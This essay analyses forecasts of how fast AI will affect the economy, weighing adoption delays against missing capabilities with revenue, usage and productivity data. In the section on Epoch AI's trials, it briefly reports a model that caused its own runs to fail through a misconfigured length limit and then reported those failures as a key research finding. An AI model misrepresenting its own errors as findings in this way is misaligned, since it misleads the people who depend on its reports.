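Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, rejects the comparison with electricity. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Byrnes argues that economists' habits of thought about labour and capital mislead them about AGI. Highly skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants join an economy immediately, and Byrnes argues that AGI will be able to do whatever they do. A skilled newcomer finds out what a firm needs, learns its procedures and asks colleagues for help, without anyone having to redesign the firm first. In replies to readers, Byrnes adds that when a population grows, demand and production both rise for almost every product, and that the same could happen with a growing number of AGIs.

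Real immigrants do not always integrate so quickly. Even good doctors who trained abroad often have to requalify before they can practise. Under existing law, an AI cannot sign a contract or answer in court for its mistakes, as a person can. Economies also usually absorb immigrants gradually, whereas adding a hundred million digital workers in one year would require a great many chips. Licensing could cause long delays in medicine or law, but much office work needs no licence.

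In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel uses Byrnes's comparison to explain why AI had produced so little value outside programming. Patel calls slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for the models' missing capabilities. He argues that AI as able as a person would be easier to hire than a person, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and share what other copies had learned. Firms that had vetted one copy could add more without risking a bad hire. They would then spend trillions of dollars a year on AI, since knowledge workers earn tens of trillions. Patel estimates that the AI labs' revenue is four orders of magnitude lower than it would be with human-level AI. The gap was probably closer to three, since Anthropic alone took in $9–10 billion in 2025, but that hardly affects the argument.

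According to Patel, the main capability AI lacks is learning on the job. A biologist once told Patel and an AI researcher that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher answered that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that every job involves a hundred such judgements a day. Training a model for each would not be worthwhile, while a person learns them from a little feedback. Patel thinks AI may need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do.

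The management scholar Ethan Mollick replies that much of the knowledge that makes firms work is unwritten. An AI can read every message at the retailer and still not know which depot manager will actually look for a lost parcel. But new employees have the same problem, and they solve it by watching and asking. An AI that learned the same way might also need months in each firm. Unwritten knowledge is therefore a strong reason to expect a long delay for AI that learns mainly from documents, but a much weaker one for the human-level AI that Byrnes and Patel have in mind.

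Radiology is a harder case for Patel. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Yet projections show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan doesn't attribute this growth to any identified capability at which radiologists still outperform AI. If he is right, missing capabilities don't explain the whole of the present lag. But this doesn't show that human-level AI would spread slowly, because an AI that reads scans well is still not a human-level worker.

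Byrnes and Patel do not settle how fast weaker systems spread. An assistant that needs tidy data, carefully set permissions and a person to check its work has to be fitted into a firm much like any other software. Even if human-level AI would spread almost at once, we could conclude only that the AI of 2025 was below human level, not that firms were already getting everything they could out of it.

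### Amodei's middle position and the data-centre example

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between these two. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*, he said that AI would spread much faster than any previous technology, "but not infinitely fast". He sees one fast exponential in what models can do and a second, later one in how widely they are used. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, is very easy to set up, yet large companies adopt it many months after startups do, because their lawyers have to approve it, it has to pass security and compliance checks, and someone has to provide it to every developer.

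Amodei was 90% confident that within ten years there would be a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a very large number of AI systems with the abilities of outstanding experts, and thought it was probably only a few years away. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or five at most. That revenue is a lower threshold than the economic transformation Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, since $2 trillion a year would be about 2% of world output, which is a little over $100 trillion. Some of the difference between a delay of two years and one of several decades therefore comes from measuring different things.

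An AI company has to forecast the delay when it orders computing power, because it must commit the money before it knows its future revenue. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to roughly $10 billion in 2025. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Suppose Anthropic trusted this trend and bought $1 trillion of computing power starting at the end of 2027. Amodei said that even with revenue of $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy (The Decoder, 2026). If the growth came a year late, revenue would be only $100 billion and the shortfall would be $900 billion. If revenue grew fivefold a year, it would reach $250 billion and the shortfall would be $750 billion.

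The example leaves out selling spare compute. Doing so might save a company that had misjudged only its own sales, but if customers everywhere were slow to adopt AI, other developers would have spare compute too. A company could therefore be sure of the capability date and still buy far less compute than the most optimistic forecast would justify.

Amodei has a commercial interest in both parts of this position. The prospect of very fast adoption helps Anthropic attract investors and customers. The claim that adoption takes time helps justify Anthropic spending less on compute than its competitors. Fortune (2026) contrasted Anthropic's spending with that of technology companies investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Anthropic's revenue is also a poor guide to the whole economy, because it grew from almost nothing and came from the firms that were quickest to adopt AI.

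### Two separate disagreements

A forecaster can compare these positions by asking about the capability date and the delay separately:

| | When human-level AI arrives | Delay before large economic effects |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Not soon, with people still better at many jobs in 50 years | Decades |
| AI Futures Project | Median dates from 2030 to 2035 | Gradual diffusion before human-level AI, then a short delay |
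| Byrnes | The argument does not depend on a date | Very short |
| Patel | Within a decade or two of late 2025 | Very short |
| Amodei | Probably within a few years | One or two years to trillions in revenue, five at the outside |

Patel combines a fairly late capability date with a short delay, as Erdil and Besiroglu do. AI's small economic effect so far cannot show whether Patel or Narayanan and Kapoor are right, because both positions predict it. An AI that clearly could learn on the job would be a better test, because Patel would expect firms to adopt it within months, while Narayanan and Kapoor would expect organisations and laws to delay adoption for much longer.

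Cunningham compared forecasts of economic growth from AI and found that they differ mainly over how capable AI will become, not how quickly firms will adopt it. This fits the joint statement, in which the two groups disagree mostly about capability. But some forecasts, including GATE and Acemoglu's estimate, leave out adoption, so they cannot differ over it. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues also disagreed more about AI's effects than about its capabilities.

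## Checking the forecasts against use, revenue and productivity

A small economic effect so far could mean that firms are slow to adopt AI, or that AI can't yet do enough of the work. Indicators between the capability date and the impact date help distinguish these explanations. In causal order, they are success on real work, the number of users, the share of working hours, revenue, productivity and GDP. The earlier indicators change sooner but are weaker evidence about the economy.

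### Success on real work

Some of the most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how the company's researchers use AI agents. Of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 23% without human intervention in March and 46% by October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The mix of tasks also changed, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, so researchers may simply have learned what to delegate. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If easy tasks go from 26% to 72% of those delegated, the success rate rises from 23% to 46% although the agent is no better. This example is extreme, but it shows why a fixed set of tasks is a better test of capability. The average also hides large differences between kinds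 of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended Ho's February trial to a larger set of Epoch AI's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the results by the standard the organisation applies to its own employees. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would still have rejected or sent back their work on every task, so the 65% is not the share of the work they could do. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a text length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

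A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard. The six included the two highest-ranked models on Epoch AI's own index of general capabilities, so a forecaster who dated the capability from such an index would have put it too early for this work.

The average score can understate progress, however, because Epoch AI drops tasks that AI has mastered. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. The delay between capability and use was short for this task, but few organisations would adopt AI faster than a small one that studies it.

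The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including architecture, animation and audio. It consists of 240 freelance projects worth an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. At launch, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, about eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 did so on 15.8%, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the gain came from better supporting software for the newer models.

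A freelance project arrives with a brief and the necessary files, so slow legal review or a badly organised company can't explain a failure. This makes the index a fairly clean measure of capability, but also easier than a job in which the worker has to find out what to do. Other tests have different selection problems. APEX-Agents tests work in banking, consulting and law. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* notes that professionals wrote its tasks from scratch and that the developers used language models to make some of them harder. It is unclear how closely the tasks still resemble work in those professions.

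### Users and working hours

AI adoption looks much greater when measured by the number of users than by how much they use it. In August 2024, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans for *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). About 40% of working-age adults had used generative AI, but workers used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours.

Both figures can be true because a person who once asked a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user. Imagine 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week. If 40 have tried AI but only 20 used it at work last week, for an hour and a half each, AI assisted 30 of the 4,000 hours worked, or 0.75%. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, a follow-up for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, put the share of work hours assisted by AI at 5.7% in August 2025, up from 4.1% in November 2024.

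Counts of firms have the same weakness, because a firm may count as an adopter when only one department uses AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) therefore look at intensity as well as adoption in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper. They find that adoption is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but that most firms don't use AI very intensively, if at all. They finished most of the analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the models of that autumn. Low intensity matters more than rapid adoption for forecasting economic impact, because a subscription affects output only if people use it.

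Hours of use are becoming a worse measure as agents take over longer tasks. If a programmer spends ten minutes instructing an agent that then works all afternoon, counting only the programmer's time leaves out several hours of AI work. The Rundown AI reports that agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. But running time can overstate what agents accomplish, since a day spent on a useless experiment counts as much as a day spent on a successful one.

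Anthropic has tried to measure AI's share of its work directly. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, weighting each task by the time a human would take to do it. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. This is close to the measure needed to answer an impact question about AI's share of work, although Claude itself provided some of the ratings. Nobody has published a comparable figure for a typical firm.

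### Revenue

Revenue is harder to inflate with casual use, because somebody has to pay. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, November 2026). This twelvefold growth is slightly faster than the tenfold curve Amodei described.

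Amodei's figure of roughly $10 billion for 2025 makes sense only as an annual rate reached near the end of the year, because quarterly revenue was still $1.4 billion that summer. The table extends that rate at tenfold growth a year. Revenue for the first two quarters is calculated from the reported growth rates of 144% and 47%.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | As an annual rate | Tenfold curve, annual rate |
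|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $19 billion | $14 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $46 billion | $24 billion |
| Third | $17 billion | $68 billion | $43 billion |

Anthropic was well ahead of the curve for tenfold annual growth, but its lead shrank in the third quarter, when it grew 47%. Tenfold annual growth requires 78% a quarter. Growing 47% every quarter would come to about 4.7-fold a year, close to the fivefold case in Amodei's bankruptcy example.

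OpenAI grew more slowly than Anthropic. Its third-quarter revenue was reportedly $10 billion, almost three times the figure a year earlier (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, November 2026). Some of Anthropic's faster growth may have come from customers who would otherwise have paid a competitor, and such growth is weak evidence of how fast the economy as a whole is adopting AI. The two companies' figures are also not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full (Axios, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, October 2026).

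Together they took in about $27 billion in the quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, their pay is now about 280 times that revenue, a gap of about two and a half orders of magnitude. Patel had put the gap at four orders of magnitude.

But AI could do all of that work without earning $30 trillion. Wages are the most that customers would pay for the same work, and competing AI companies may charge far less. If competition pushed the price of AI labour down to 1% of the wage it replaced, automating every knowledge worker's job would bring in $300 billion a year, and revenue of $108 billion would be more than a third of that.

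Revenue also understates growth in use when prices fall. Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Carollo and colleagues, estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. If prices for a given quality fell as fast, a company whose revenue rose twelvefold in a year would have sold 36 times as much AI. Some use brings in no revenue. The median OpenAI researcher's agents did work worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and no customer paid for it. People who run freely downloadable models on their own computers also pay the developer nothing, though fewer than 6% of American consumers who used AI used open models in March 2026.

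Revenue overstates adoption when buyers are experimenting. Suppose a bank buys 10,000 licences at $30 a month each, and 1,500 employees use them. The developer books $3.6 million a year, but only $540,000 of that is for licences in use, and the bank may not renew. Renewal rates and spending by customers who have had the product for two years would be better evidence of adoption than total sales.

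### Productivity

Productivity, or output per hour worked, is the first of these indicators to measure what the economy gets from AI. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effect on productivity appears small so far. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they attribute this to earlier causes because most of the pickup came before generative AI had spread. The timing is strong evidence that AI didn't start the pickup, though it doesn't rule out AI helping to keep growth up since then. In the labour market, they find some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, with most of the transition probably still to come.

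More recent figures show no acceleration in productivity growth. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, November 2026).

By a rough calculation, AI would have raised total output per hour by about 0.9% if it assisted 5.7% of work hours in August 2025 and raised output in those hours by 15%, the gain in the customer-support study mentioned earlier. That adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the nearly three years since ChatGPT came out, and growth often changes by more than that for unrelated reasons. The productivity statistics are good evidence against a large effect, but they could easily fail to show one of this size.

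Integration can lower measured productivity at first. While the retailer in the earlier example pays staff to correct help pages and test refund rules, productivity statistics include their hours but not the better support operation they are building. Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying*, expects businesses to be eager to announce returns on their AI investments. But they may be just as eager to announce returns they only hope for, so output per hour is better evidence, even though it comes later.

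### GDP and the cost of building AI

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, November 2026), partly because businesses invested in AI. But GDP counts a new data centre as investment when a company builds it, whether or not the AI inside ever helps anyone work, so strong growth can come from the expectation that AI will be useful.

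Imports reduce the effect of data-centre spending on US GDP. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and $6 billion of that goes on foreign chips, the project adds $4 billion to GDP, because statisticians subtract imports. *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (金融界, 2026), an account of the Federal Reserve paper, reports that planned data-centre investment has passed $1 trillion, but that imports offset part of the stimulus. Data centres also compete with other construction. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) says the data-centre boom pushes interest rates up, though lower investment in housing offsets this for now.

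Investment adds to GDP growth only while it is rising. If companies spend $50 billion on data centres in one quarter and $50 billion in the next, the second quarter's spending keeps GDP high but adds nothing to its growth. An investment boom could therefore push growth past a forecaster's threshold for a year and then fade, even if using AI produced almost no gain.

Carollo and colleagues note that AI companies already account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output, so a productivity figure for the whole economy mixes the growth of companies that sell AI with the gains of those that buy it. A forecasting question about AI's impact can guard against this by asking about output per hour in industries that buy AI but do not produce it, such as insurance or retail.

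### Telling slow adoption from missing capability

The aggregate figures can't establish why the effect is still small. Comparing groups that differ in only one of the two obstacles is more useful.

New firms have no old software to replace and no established jobs to redesign. If AI could do most bookkeeping, a new bookkeeping firm could start with very few employees and charge less than its older competitors. If such firms appear while the older ones carry on as before, slow adoption is the likely obstacle. If the new firms hire as many bookkeepers per client as the old ones, AI probably can't do the work yet. The firms compared have to sell the same service to similar customers, because founders tend to choose businesses in which AI already works well.

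Differences in regulation allow a similar test. In the United States, software that reads X-rays of people generally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before sale, but software that reads X-rays of animals does not. If veterinary clinics relied on AI for most scans and hospitals did not, rules and liability would explain the hospitals' lower use better than missing capability would. Low use in both would suggest missing capability, though the veterinary market is smaller and developers may have put less effort into it.

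The third comparison covers places where integration is already done, such as AI laboratories. At OpenAI, agents still failed to finish more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that people had stepped in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Missing capability is therefore still an obstacle to fully automating AI research.

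Adoption was uneven even there. Kahn said that a few employees ran many agents and most used them sparingly. By October, more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. The two descriptions may not be quite comparable, but they suggest that employees can come to use agents more heavily within months once access and integration are no longer problems.

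AI that can't replace a researcher may still be very valuable. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. But if the finding is roughly right, some firms are already getting large gains from AI that fails many tasks, while most American firms use it little or not at all. Slow adoption could then be delaying modest gains across the economy, while missing capabilities delay full automation.

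### A worked update

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will do half of all accounting work. AI does little of it now, and the forecaster thinks slow adoption and missing capability are equally likely reasons. If slow adoption is the reason, AI can already do the work and the wait is 5 years. If missing capability is the reason, AI has to improve before firms can adopt it, and the wait is 10 years. The expected wait is therefore 7.5 years.

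The forecaster then learns that new accounting firms hand most of their work to AI. This had a probability of 0.6 if adoption is the obstacle. If capability is missing, it had a probability of only 0.1, perhaps because some clients accept poor work. By Bayes' rule, the probability of slow adoption becomes

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.86

and the expected wait falls to 0.86 × 5 + 0.14 × 10, or about 5.7 years. Had the new firms turned out to work much like the old ones, the probability of slow adoption would have fallen to 31% and the expected wait would have risen to 8.5 years.

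The result depends heavily on the 0.1 probability given to the observation under missing capability. If the new firms had picked only the simplest clients, that probability might have been 0.3. The probability of slow adoption would then rise only to 67%, and the expected wait would be 6.7 years. The forecaster should report both possible waits along with the 5.7-year average, since in this example the wait is either 5 years or 10.
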